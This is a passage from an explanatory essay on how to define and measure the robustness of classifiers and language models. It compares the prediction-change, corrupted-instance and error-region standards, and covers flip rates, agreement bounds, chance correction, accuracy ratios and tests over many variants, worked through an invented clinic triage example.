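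Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, show how the usual definition can spoil training. Their models give a probability for each label, so they measure error as a distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The usual training objective compares the model's probabilities at *x*′ with the true ones at *x*, like corrupted instance. Pang and colleagues propose comparing them with the true ones at *x*′, like error region. For each case they take the largest distance within reach, and then they average over cases. If *C* is the same average for the distance between the true probabilities at *x* and at *x*′, the two errors satisfy

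> | *R*<sub>CI</sub> − *C* | ≤ *R*<sub>ER</sub> ≤ *R*<sub>CI</sub> + *C*

*C* measures how much the true answer changes within reach of the transformation. Reducing *R*<sub>CI</sub> lowers the upper bound on *R*<sub>ER</sub>, which explains why the usual objective often works. But if training drives *R*<sub>CI</sub> to 0, *R*<sub>ER</sub> must be at least *C*. In a small artificial example with *C* of about 0.12, both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once *R*<sub>CI</sub> dropped below 0.12, *R*<sub>ER</sub> began to rise because the model's answer changed less than the true answer did.

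### A true rule of 2 features and a learned rule of 20

Diochnos and colleagues also compare the standards on rules that require several features to be present at once (monotone conjunctions). Suppose the clinic records each message as a list of yes-or-no features (bits), such as chest pain, breathlessness and fever. Each feature is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Under the true rule, a message is urgent if it mentions both chest pain and breathlessness. The system has learned to label a message urgent only if it contains those two features and 18 irrelevant ones, 20 in all.

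Robustness here means the average number of features that someone has to alter to cause a failure, so a higher number is better. For prediction change, Diochnos and colleagues prove that it is

> Rob<sub>PC</sub> = |*h*| / 2 + 2<sup>−|*h*|</sup>

where |*h*| is the number of features in the learned rule. The first term is the average number of required features that are missing. To change the answer from "not urgent" to "urgent", someone has to add all of them, and on average 10 of 20 are missing. The second term covers the rare message that has all 20, where removing any one feature changes the answer. This has a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million, so the robustness is just over 10.

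Causing an actual mistake takes far fewer alterations. The learned rule is wrong about any message that mentions chest pain and breathlessness but lacks at least one of the 18 irrelevant features. To produce such a message, someone adds whichever of the two relevant features are missing, which takes at most two alterations. If all 18 irrelevant features happen to be present, a third alteration removes one. Diochnos and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the average, where |*c*| is the number of features in the true rule:

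> Rob<sub>ER</sub> ≤ 1 + min( |*h*|, |*c*| ) = 1 + 2 = 3

In this example the average is only about 1 because, on average, one of the two relevant features is missing. The table compares the learned rule with a system that has learned the true rule exactly.

| | True rule of 2 features | Learned rule of 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 0% | about 25% |
| Robustness, prediction change | 1.25 | about 10 |
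| Robustness, corrupted instance | 1.25 | about 7.75 |
| Robustness, error region | infinite | about 1 |

Under prediction change, the faulty rule looks eight times as robust as the perfect one. The faulty rule labels all but about one message in a million "not urgent", so its answer is hard to change. It already mislabels the quarter of messages that mention both chest pain and breathlessness. Corrupted instance counts those mistakes, which lowers the rule's figure from 10 to 7.75. But for the remaining messages, it still registers a failure only when the rule's answer becomes "urgent", even if the alterations have already made "urgent" the correct answer.

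The discrepancy can remain even when the original error is small. Diochnos and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on messages with 100 features (theirs were abstract strings of bits). The algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 features and drops any that is missing from a positive example. When the true rule had 20 or more features, positive examples were so rare that the algorithm almost never saw one among its 7,232 training examples, so it kept all 100 features. This rule was wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Its robustness was about 50 under prediction change, but under error region it was only about half the number of features in the true rule, or about 10 for a true rule of 20 features.

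The system in this experiment was nearly always right at first, so the discrepancy comes from the failure of truth proximity. Adding features one by one eventually changes the correct answer to "yes", but the learned rule still outputs "no". Independent yes-or-no features are unlike real messages, and Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover images or speech. The experiment still shows that the standards can give very different results for the same system.

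### Splitting the robust error

A system can fail under corrupted instance because it was wrong from the start or because a change made it wrong. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. They call the corrupted-instance risk "robust error" and prove that

> *R*<sub>rob</sub> = *R*<sub>nat</sub> + *R*<sub>bdy</sub>

The natural error, *R*<sub>nat</sub>, is the share of original cases that the system gets wrong. The boundary error, *R*<sub>bdy</sub>, is the share that it gets right but answers differently for at least one transformed version within reach. It is called the boundary error because a small change can alter the answer only if the case is close to the boundary between inputs that the system assigns to different classes.

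To prove the equation, split the cases by whether the system was right at first:

1. If it was wrong, the case counts towards the robust error, because the set of versions includes the unchanged case, and *h*(*x*) ≠ *c*(*x*). These cases add up to *R*<sub>nat</sub>.
2. If it was right, *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*). The case then counts only if some version has *h*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*), which is the same as *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*). These cases add up to *R*<sub>bdy</sub>.

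Every case belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the two shares add up to the whole.

Zhang and colleagues write this for two classes, −1 and +1. Their *f* is a score whose sign gives the class, so an answer is right when *f*(*X*) × *Y* is positive, where *Y* is the correct class. The proof above doesn't need scores and works for any number of classes, but it assumes that the tester uses the original correct answer throughout, that the set of versions includes the unchanged case, and that the system always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model that answers the same message differently on a second run violates the last assumption.

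Suppose the assistant mislabels 100 of 1,000 original messages. For 60 of the 900 it labels correctly, the label changes under at least one of six date formats. The robust error is 10% + 6% = 16%. If the tester scores only the six new formats, the equation may not hold. For example, the assistant might label 30 of the 100 mislabelled messages correctly in all six formats, and the tester would then find an error of 13%.

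The two parts call for different remedies, and Zhang and colleagues used the split to design a training method called TRADES. It minimises a stand-in for the natural error plus a penalty for giving different answers to *x* and *x*′. The penalty is a form of prediction change, applied to every case. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats an earlier objection that the penalty pulls the two answers together even when the answer to *x* is wrong. The boundary error excludes those cases. In the example with stripes, a light penalty leads to the perfect classifier, and a very heavy one leads to the classifier that always answers "positive".

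### What each standard needs

| Measure | *h*(*x*) | *h*(*x*′) | *c*(*x*) | *c*(*x*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | needed | needed | | |
| Corrupted instance | | needed | needed | |
| Error region | | needed | | needed |
| Right at first, then changed | needed | needed | needed | |

A tester can obtain *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x*′) by running the system, and an ordinary test set supplies *c*(*x*). It usually doesn't supply *c*(*x*′), which is why Wang and colleagues call the error-region standard "typically not measurable". If the clinic has labels for 1,000 messages and rewrites each in six ways, it needs 6,000 new labels. Using a program that searches for the most harmful rewrite makes labeling harder, because nobody knows in advance which rewrites it will pick.

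The tester does not need new labels when the transformation either preserves the correct answer by construction or changes it in a known way. Measuring the error-region risk then takes no more work than measuring the corrupted-instance risk. For free-form paraphrases, the tester can estimate the share of invalid pairs from a sample. With one random rewrite per message, the two risks differ by at most that share.

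This estimate is less useful after a search for the worst rewrite. A good assistant changes its label mostly when the correct label changes, so a search for changed labels will tend to find invalid rewrites. Even if only 2% of all rewrites are invalid, they could make up most of what the search returns.

### The case for each standard

Diochnos and colleagues favour the error region because it is the only one of the three standards under which every failure is a wrong answer. A perfect system also has zero risk under this standard, however much the correct answer varies between inputs.

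This standard excuses every change of answer that turns out to be correct, but it can still be severe for imperfect systems. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if inputs are random strings of *n* bits, any classifier with an error of 1% can be brought to an error of 50% by altering at most 1.52 × √*n* bits per input, or 152 bits when *n* is 10,000. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), the same three researchers extend the result to many other kinds of input. They also prove a counterpart for prediction change, in which small alterations change the answers of every classifier that isn't almost constant, including a perfect one. On such inputs, only a system that gives nearly everything the same label can have a low prediction-change risk.

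The practical argument for corrupted instance is that the answer key already exists. Wang and colleagues choose it because they want to measure how well a network performs, which prediction change doesn't do. Language model benchmarks commonly use it too. Romanou and colleagues report that changed words and added context lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as that of open-weight models. Such results depend on truth proximity, which Kodavali and Singh explicitly assume in their own tests.

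Prediction change needs no answer key, so the clinic could measure it on every message it receives. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* cites an argument that if robustness means stability around naturally occurring inputs, learning it shouldn't require labels. Prediction change is also the natural standard when the question is about stability, for example whether two patients who describe the same symptoms in different words get the same label.

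Diochnos and colleagues distinguish the definition of risk from the methods for estimating it, and accept that prediction change and corrupted instance might serve as approximations when nobody knows *c*(*x*′). This seems the most sensible position for a clinic that wants to know how often rewording causes mistakes. The clinic can measure either one, provided that it also reports the original error rate and the estimated share of invalid pairs, which limit how wrong the approximation can be.

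Recent work on language models still mixes the standards. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says a robust model should give consistent results or lose less performance, which could mean the prediction change or the corrupted instance standard. Its notation gives the transformed data their own labels, *Y*′, as the error region standard would require. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as preserving correct behaviour, but its stability metric measures how far the model's outputs move. A model that repeated its mistakes would score well on that metric but would not meet the definition.

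## Accuracy and consistency in paired cases

A tester who has an answer key can measure accuracy and stability on the same pairs. Suppose the tester gives a language model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, rewords each question once, and asks the model again. Each question has one correct option, and rewording doesn't change it, so the same key works for both versions.

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong | Total |
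|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 80 questions that went from right to wrong are losses, and the 80 that went from wrong to right are gains. Of the 120 questions the model got wrong both times, it chose the same wrong option twice for 70 and two different wrong options for 50. The tester can distinguish these two groups only by saving which option the model chose, not just whether it was right.

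These five counts are enough to calculate all the usual measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | How often is the model right on the original questions? | (720 + 80) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Transformed accuracy | How often is it right on the reworded questions? | (720 + 80) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Accuracy drop | How much accuracy does rewording cost overall? | 80% − 80% | 0 |
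| Answer consistency | How often does it give both versions the same answer? | (720 + 70) / 1,000 | 79% |
| Correctness agreement | How often are its two answers both right or both wrong? | (720 + 70 + 50) / 1,000 | 84% |
| Both right | How often does it get the question right in either wording? | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Retention | When the original answer was right, how often is the new one right? | 720 / 800 | 90% |
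| Recovery | When the original answer was wrong, how often is the new one right? | 80 / 200 | 40% |

Retention is a share of the 800 questions that the model got right at first, and recovery is a share of the 200 that it got wrong. The other measures all use the full 1,000. If *A* is the original accuracy and *B* the transformed accuracy, then

> *B* = *A* × retention + (1 − *A*) × recovery = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

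A supplier could call this model 90%, 84%, 79% or 72% robust, depending on the calculation. If two people word the same question differently and both need the correct answer, the relevant figure is 72%. The remaining 28% is the robust error from the previous section, with one rewording allowed. The model answered 20% of the questions incorrectly in their original wording and another 8% incorrectly only after the rewording.

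### Four meanings of "flip rate"

Many papers report a "flip rate", but they define a flip differently and divide by different totals, so the same 1,000 questions give four different rates.

| What counts as a flip | Calculation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, out of all pairs | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| Right to wrong, out of originally right answers | 80 / 800 | 10% |
| Right to wrong or wrong to right, out of all pairs | 160 / 1,000 | 16% |
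| Any change of answer, out of all pairs | 210 / 1,000 | 21% |

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, use the definition that gives 8%. Thakur and colleagues report how often a rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one, which corresponds to the 10%. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use the definition that gives 16%, though they compare two versions of a model instead of two versions of a question. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which studies how models react to the order of answer options, also counts a change from one wrong option to another, as the definition that gives 21% does.

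Dutta and colleagues left out changes between wrong answers partly because two wrong answers in free text rarely match exactly, so counting every mismatch would inflate the rate. They also suggest that users of multiple-choice systems may care less about such changes. But on their multiple-choice tests, including these changes would have raised the number of flips by about 20% to 40%. They seem worth recording, because a user who asks twice and gets two different wrong answers at least has a warning that something is wrong.

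### How gains and losses cancel

Both accuracies include the 720 questions that the model got right twice. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes them and leaves only the gains and losses:

> *B* − *A* = (gains − losses) / number of pairs = (80 − 80) / 1,000 = 0

Gains may seem unlikely ever to match losses, because this model has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. For the two to be equal, the recovery rate (40%) must be four times the loss rate (10%). A random change to a wrong answer would also often produce another wrong option.

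Dutta and colleagues encountered this puzzle when they compressed language models, for instance by storing their numbers less precisely. Accuracy usually changed by no more than two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. They explain it with the "top margin", the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and the next most probable. Small disturbances mostly change answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. In one test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

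This explains part of the balance, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose that model had been right 60% of the time. It would lose 5.0% of those correct answers, or 3.0 points. It would also change some of its wrong answers, on questions making up 5.3% of the total. If 40% of those changes were to the correct option, a little more than the one in three expected by chance, it would gain 2.1 points. Accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, even though losses clearly exceeded gains. A small net change can mean that gains and losses balance, or just that neither is very large.

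Rewording produces similar results. Tran previews a study that applied the `confusable_words` transformation, which swaps words such as "their" and "there", to the 1,172 science questions of ARC-Challenge, leaving the answer options unchanged. The net change in accuracy was near zero on every model, yet about fifty answers changed on each.

The mean net change was −0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions. If all fifty changes were between right and wrong, a typical model had roughly 30 losses and 20 gains. This split is only an estimate, because Tran doesn't give the separate counts and the full study is still to come. Tran also prints twelve examples of changed answers, all of them losses. Because the examples omit gains, they make the edits look purely harmful. The mean understates how many answers this edit changed, because gains and losses partly cancel out.

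*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports all four counts from tests in which the researchers added "none of the above" as an option to questions about medical images.

| | New answer right | New answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 859 | 270 |
| Original wrong | 230 | 1,239 |

Accuracy falls by 1.5 points (40 questions), from 43.5% to 41.9%, but 500 of the 2,598 answers changed between right and wrong, so correctness agreement is 81%. Answer consistency could be anywhere from 33% to 81%, because the counts don't show how many of the 1,239 pairs of wrong answers matched.

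More recent models show the same cancellation. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. They asked each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it, which gave each question two success rates. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the change in the success rate of question *i*, and *N* is the number of questions, their two main figures are

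> average change = (1/*N*) Σ Δ<sub>i</sub>
>
> instability = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ<sub>i</sub>|

Rises and falls in accuracy cancel out in the average change, but both add to the instability. If each question had been asked only once in each form, every Δ<sub>i</sub> would be −1, 0 or 1, and instability would be the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, or 16% for the invented model.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1 had an average change of 0.0 points and an instability of 4.3%, after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the random variation. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with an average change of +0.3 points and an instability of 2.4%.

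Reporting only the difference between gains and losses would also hide that they involved different kinds of error. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions whose success rate had changed by more than 20%. On MMLU-Pro, miscalculations made up 62% of the errors that the meaningless text introduced and 37% of those it removed.

### What two accuracy figures can reveal

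Since equal accuracies can hide any number of cancelling changes, it is worth asking how much instability they allow. Let *p* be the share of questions that the model gets right in both versions. *A* is made up of these questions and the losses, and *B* of these questions and the gains, so

> losses = *A* − *p*
>
> gains = *B* − *p*
>
> both wrong = 1 − *A* − *B* + *p*

Correctness agreement is the share both right plus the share both wrong:

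> agreement = 1 − *A* − *B* + 2*p*

Agreement therefore rises with *p*, and the limits on *p* set the limits on agreement. No share can be negative, which leaves two constraints:

- *p* can't exceed the smaller of *A* and *B*. At that maximum, agreement is 1 − |*A* − *B*|.
- *p* can't be less than 0 or less than *A* + *B* − 1. If *A* + *B* is more than 1, the minimum is *p* = *A* + *B* − 1, and agreement has the same value. Otherwise the minimum is *p* = 0, and agreement is 1 − *A* − *B*. Both cases come to |*A* + *B* − 1|.

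Together they give

> |*A* + *B* − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*A* − *B*|

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) state the same bounds in *Beyond accuracy* for two observers who classify the same images, such as a person and a neural network. In a robustness test, the two "observers" are the same model, given first the original input and then the reworded one.

With both accuracies at 80%, agreement can be anything from 60% to 100%.

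| | Lowest agreement | The example | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 720 | 800 |
| Losses | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Gains | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 120 | 200 |
| Accuracy, original and transformed | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| Correctness agreement | 60% | 84% | 100% |

A supplier who reports only that accuracy was 80% both before and after the transformation could be describing any of these three models, even though one never switches between right and wrong answers and another switches on 400 of 1,000 questions.

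The range of possible agreement narrows as accuracy approaches 100%. If both accuracies are 95%, agreement is at least 90%, because errors can affect at most 10% of pairs. This is one reason accurate models tend to look stable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate, and notes that accuracy caps the flip rate. However, the correlation also held where the cap had no effect, so the cap alone doesn't explain it.

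Correctness agreement is also high when accuracy is very low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-4.1 scored 3.8% without the meaningless text and 3.6% with it. If each question were asked once with the text and once without it, correctness agreement at those accuracies would have to be at least 92.6%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang warn that the model's instability on this exam (1.0%) may be low partly because there was little room for change.

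Answer consistency has the same upper bound as correctness agreement, but its lower bound can be lower when questions have three or more options, because a model can give two different wrong answers. At accuracies of 3.8% and 3.6%, answer consistency could be 0% even though correctness agreement must be at least 92.6%. With only two options, the two measures are always equal because there is only one wrong answer.

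### Correcting for agreement by chance

An agreement of 84% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that is usually right will usually be right twice. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann calculate how often two observers would agree if their errors were independent:

> expected agreement = *A* × *B* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *B*) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

They then measure how far the observed agreement exceeds this with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa for Chen and Besenk's annotators (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement):

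> κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. A second model with 95% accuracy on both versions and 91% agreement looks steadier than the first, which has 84% agreement. But the second model's expected agreement by chance is 90.5%, so its κ is only about 0.05. It makes few errors, but after rewording it gets almost entirely different questions wrong.

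κ has its own problems as a measure of robustness. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both accuracies are 100%, since the formula then divides by zero. It also can't be high when the two accuracies are far apart. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proves that if the accuracies differ by *d*, κ is at most (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). A rewording that lowers accuracy by 20 points therefore limits κ to 0.62, even if it produces no gains at all. A low κ could come from a general drop in accuracy or from a reshuffling of errors.

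Independence is also a very low standard here, because we would expect a model's errors to overlap when it answers nearly the same question twice. A κ above 0 is therefore unremarkable. Independence makes sense as a baseline for comparing a person with a neural network, which may have little in common.

### The accuracy ratio

Some researchers divide the transformed accuracy by the original accuracy instead of subtracting. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as searching the web or changing a customer's booking. They reworded each task five times and defined prompt robustness as

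> *R* = min( *B* / *A*, 1 )

For the invented model, this is min(0.8 / 0.8, 1) = 1, a perfect score, although 160 of its 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Splitting the transformed accuracy into its two parts shows how this happens:

> *B* / *A* = (720 + 80) / 800 = 0.90 + 0.10

The 0.90 is retention, and the 0.10 comes from gains on questions that the model originally got wrong. Without gains, the ratio would equal retention, which is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after the rewording. With gains, the ratio overstates that share.

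Capping the ratio at 1 keeps the score between 0 and 1, like Rabanser and colleagues' other measures. It also gives no extra credit for an improvement, which is reasonable because the improvement might only mean that the original questions were badly worded. But the cap gives a model that improves a lot the same score as one whose accuracy doesn't change. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's tests, putting 10,000 tokens of meaningless text before each question raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 57.2% to 65.7%. The uncapped ratio is 1.15 and the capped one is 1. The capped score hides how sensitive the model was to the added text. Its instability was 13.6%, the highest of any model on any of the four benchmarks.

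The cap can also make a model look worse. Suppose its uncapped ratio is 0.9 on one benchmark and 1.1 on another. The average is 1.0 without the cap but 0.95 with it, because the cap removes the rise and keeps the fall. If the rise and fall were due to chance, the capped average would indicate a weakness that doesn't exist.

Rabanser and colleagues used the same ratio to test how agents cope with tool faults and format changes, and most models scored close to 1. They conclude that the models recover reliably from tool errors. The ratio is good evidence that the overall success rate held up, but it doesn't show that the same tasks succeeded. One of their two benchmarks had 26 usable tasks. If each task were run once with faults and once without, and two succeeded only with faults while two others succeeded only without them, the ratio would be 1 even though 15% of the tasks had changed outcome.

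A ratio also treats a fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% like a fall from 10% to 9%. Both give 0.9, but the model loses eight correct answers per hundred questions in the first case and one in the second. Publishing both accuracies alongside the ratio shows this difference, but it doesn't show changes in individual answers that cancel out.

### Looking only at the original successes

A tester can check whether rewording breaks correct answers by using only the questions that the model originally got right. Newly correct answers then can't offset newly wrong ones. Han, Rizk and Santosh took this approach with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They made 677 pairs of original and changed problems. In 341 pairs they replaced all the characters' names, and in 336 they rewrote numbers in an equivalent format, for example "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". They discarded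 any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous.

Three models answered both versions with greedy decoding, which means that the model always picks the most probable next token. A pair counted as a flip if the model solved the original problem and failed the changed one. With *a*\* for the correct answer, *q* for the original problem and *q*′ for the changed one, the condition is

> *f*(*q*) = *a*\* and *f*(*q*′) ≠ *a*\*

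| Model | All 677 pairs | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are high rates for such small edits. In all three models, changing the number format did more harm than changing the names. The models are small and older than today's leading ones, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

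The percentages are shares of all pairs, including those in which the model failed the original problem. Mistral's 45.1% corresponds to about 305 of the 677. Converting these rates to retention requires the original accuracy, which Han and colleagues don't report. Qwen's 18.2% loss rate in the name test would mean 74% retention if it solved 70% of the original problems, and 80% retention if it solved 90%.

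They don't report gains either, so the size of the accuracy drop is unknown. Mistral's result on number formats is high enough to set a minimum. It must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in order to lose that many. It also failed at least 63.1% of the changed ones, so it solved at most 36.9% of them. Accuracy therefore fell by at least 26.2 points, whatever the gains were. In general, if losses make up a share *L* of all pairs, gains can make up at most 1 − *L*, and

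> drop ≥ *L* − (1 − *L*) = 2*L* − 1

This gives a positive minimum only when *L* is above one half. All the other rates in the table are below that, so in principle they are compatible with no drop. Gains probably did not cancel Llama's losses of 43.8%, but they could plausibly have offset a good part of Qwen's 18.2% on names.

Another drawback of counting losses alone is that some of the original successes were lucky. Suppose a system guesses at random on 1,600 four-option questions and gets 400 right. It guesses again on the reworded versions and gets 100 of those 400 right.

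| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 100 | 300 |
| Original wrong | 300 | 900 |

The rewording had no effect on accuracy, which was 25% both times. But a tester who looked only at the 400 successes would report that rewording broke 75% of the correct answers. Those successes were lucky guesses, and luck doesn't carry over to a second attempt (statisticians call this regression to the mean). The 300 gains would have been a clue, but the tester left out that part of the table.

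Real models don't guess at random, but many of their correct answers are only slightly more probable than the next option. Dutta and colleagues found that answers with a small top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two leading options, were much more likely to change after compression. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordering the options mostly changed answers for which this margin was close to zero. When a question whose answer changed is compared with one whose answer didn't, the changed one has the smaller margin about 85% of the time.

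A transformation can change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors, at a low and a high intensity. When a few accents were missing from a question about dividing 30,000 by 10 twice, Qwen3-14B still chose the correct answer, 300, but with a different probability. It switched to a wrong option when another accent was removed. Over all 3,360 test questions, the heavier edits lowered the six models' accuracy by only 0.63 to 1.79 points. The Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, got worse for every model. Some of that deterioration can occur without any answer changing, so it wouldn't appear in a table of right and wrong answers.

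Retention is still a useful measure. If a clinic's staff have checked that an assistant answers certain questions correctly, they reasonably want to know how many of those answers will stay correct when the questions are reworded. The tester should report recovery alongside retention. When retention is low, high recovery suggests that the model's answers are changing in both directions, while low recovery suggests that the rewording makes the questions harder.

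### Whether changes that cancel matter

Changes that cancel out are arguably harmless. If each patient sends the clinic one message, in whatever words come to mind, an assistant with 80% accuracy on both wordings will mislabel one message in five. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might suffice for compressed models if the task closely matches the benchmark.

They reply that models mostly do other work, such as writing long answers, and that multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of how well they do it. On a test of two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar. This is evidence that flips can reveal damage that accuracy doesn't. But the test involved changes to the model, so it doesn't show that a model whose answers depend on wording will also write worse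 answers.

People do ask the same question in different words. A patient may rephrase a message that got an unhelpful response, or a receptionist may retype it. The invented model changes its answer to 21% of reworded questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang argue that when an agent takes many steps in a row, one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action, and a gain on another task doesn't undo it.

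Some errors can also do more harm than others. Suppose the 80 losses are urgent messages that the assistant now labels not urgent, and the 80 gains are routine messages that it no longer labels urgent. Accuracy is unchanged, and the clinic has fewer false alarms, but 80 patients who need prompt care will have to wait. To notice this, the clinic has to count gains and losses separately for urgent and routine messages.

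## Many variants and repeated runs of each case

A patient might have written the same message in many ways, and a language model might answer each version differently from run to run, so one run of one rewording is a small sample. A fuller test uses a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each variant (the original or one transformed version). The tester may run every cell several times. In the invented grid below, a system answers five multiple-choice questions once in each of four wordings. The correct option is always A.

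| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | C | A | D |

These 20 answers give six quite different scores.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over variants | 11 of 20 answers are right | 55% |
| Accuracy on the worst single variant | wording 4: 2 of 5 | 40% |
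| All-variants accuracy | only question 1 is right in every wording | 20% |
| Any-variant accuracy | every question except 4 is right at least once | 80% |
| Agreement of all answers | questions 1 and 4 | 40% |
| Mean pairwise agreement | (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 0) / 5 | 60% |

For pairwise agreement, each question has six pairs of answers. In question 2, three of the six pairs match, so it contributes 1/2.

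Accuracy on the worst single variant matters to a clinic whose booking software puts every message into one format. All-variants accuracy is stricter, because the wording that causes an error can differ from question to question. With repeated runs, the tester also has to decide whether the system must answer a variant correctly every time, or only most of the time, for that variant to count as correct.

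### The order of the measures

Four of the measures always come in the same order:

> all-variants ≤ worst single variant ≤ mean over variants ≤ any-variant

The proof has three steps:

1. A case that is right in every variant is right in the worst one. The worst variant's accuracy is therefore at least the all-variants accuracy.
2. The mean of several accuracies can't be below the lowest of them.
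3. A case that is right in one particular variant also counts towards any-variant accuracy. Any-variant accuracy is therefore at least as high as the accuracy on each variant, and so at least as high as their mean.

Agreement of all answers can't exceed mean pairwise agreement, because a case with full agreement adds 1 to both totals, and any other case adds 0 to the first and at least 0 to the second. Agreement of all answers also can't be lower than all-variants accuracy, provided that all correct answers to a case count as the same.

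Agreement can be higher or lower than mean accuracy. A system that answered B everywhere would have 100% agreement and 0% accuracy. If every row looked like question 2, accuracy would be 75% and agreement of all answers would be 0%.

Any-variant accuracy minus all-variants accuracy is the share of cases with both right and wrong answers. In the grid, this is 60% (questions 2, 3 and 5).

### Why the number of variants matters

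Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on every variant. If its errors are independent, it gets all *k* variants of a case right with probability 0.95<sup>k</sup>. If the same 5% of cases fail every time, the probability is 95% however many variants there are.

| Variants | All right, independent errors | All right, same cases always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
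| 24 | 29% | 95% |

An all-variants accuracy of 29% could therefore come from a system that gets one answer in twenty wrong. That may still be a serious weakness, but it differs from failing on 71% of messages however they are worded. Any-variant accuracy has the opposite bias, and for the same system it would be almost exactly 100% with 24 variants and independent errors.

Two teams can't compare all-variants scores if one used five variants and the other used 24. The second team can fix this by calculating what a random selection of five would have given. If a system gets *s* of *n* variants of a case right, the chance that *r* of them drawn at random are all right is

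> C(*s*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*)

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. For a case with 22 of 24 variants right and a selection of five, this is 62%. The team averages this figure over all cases. Mean accuracy and mean pairwise agreement don't need the correction, because adding more variants of the same kind makes them more precise without pushing them up or down.

Accuracy on the worst single variant also tends to fall as the number of variants grows, partly because more variants mean more chances of an unlucky result. For a fair figure, a tester can identify the worst variant using half of the cases and measure its accuracy on the other half.

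### Comparing every pair of strengths

When the variants differ in strength, a single average doesn't show the strength at which performance drops. *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that works well on rotations below 10 degrees and badly beyond that. Its average performance over the whole range would be poor, but the classifier might still be good enough for a scanner that never tilts a page by more than 5 degrees.

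Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, proposed comparing the outputs at every pair of strengths. In one of their tests, they rotated each image from −15 to 15 degrees in steps of one degree, which makes 31 versions. For every two angles *i* and *j*, they took the difference between the classifier's highest confidence scores, squared it, averaged it over the images and took the square root:

> δ<sub>ij</sub> = √( mean over *x* of [ conf(*t*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)) − conf(*t*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)) ]² )

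Here *t*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is image *x* rotated to angle *i*. The results fill a 31 × 31 table, which was displayed as a picture. The same was done with signals from inside the network.

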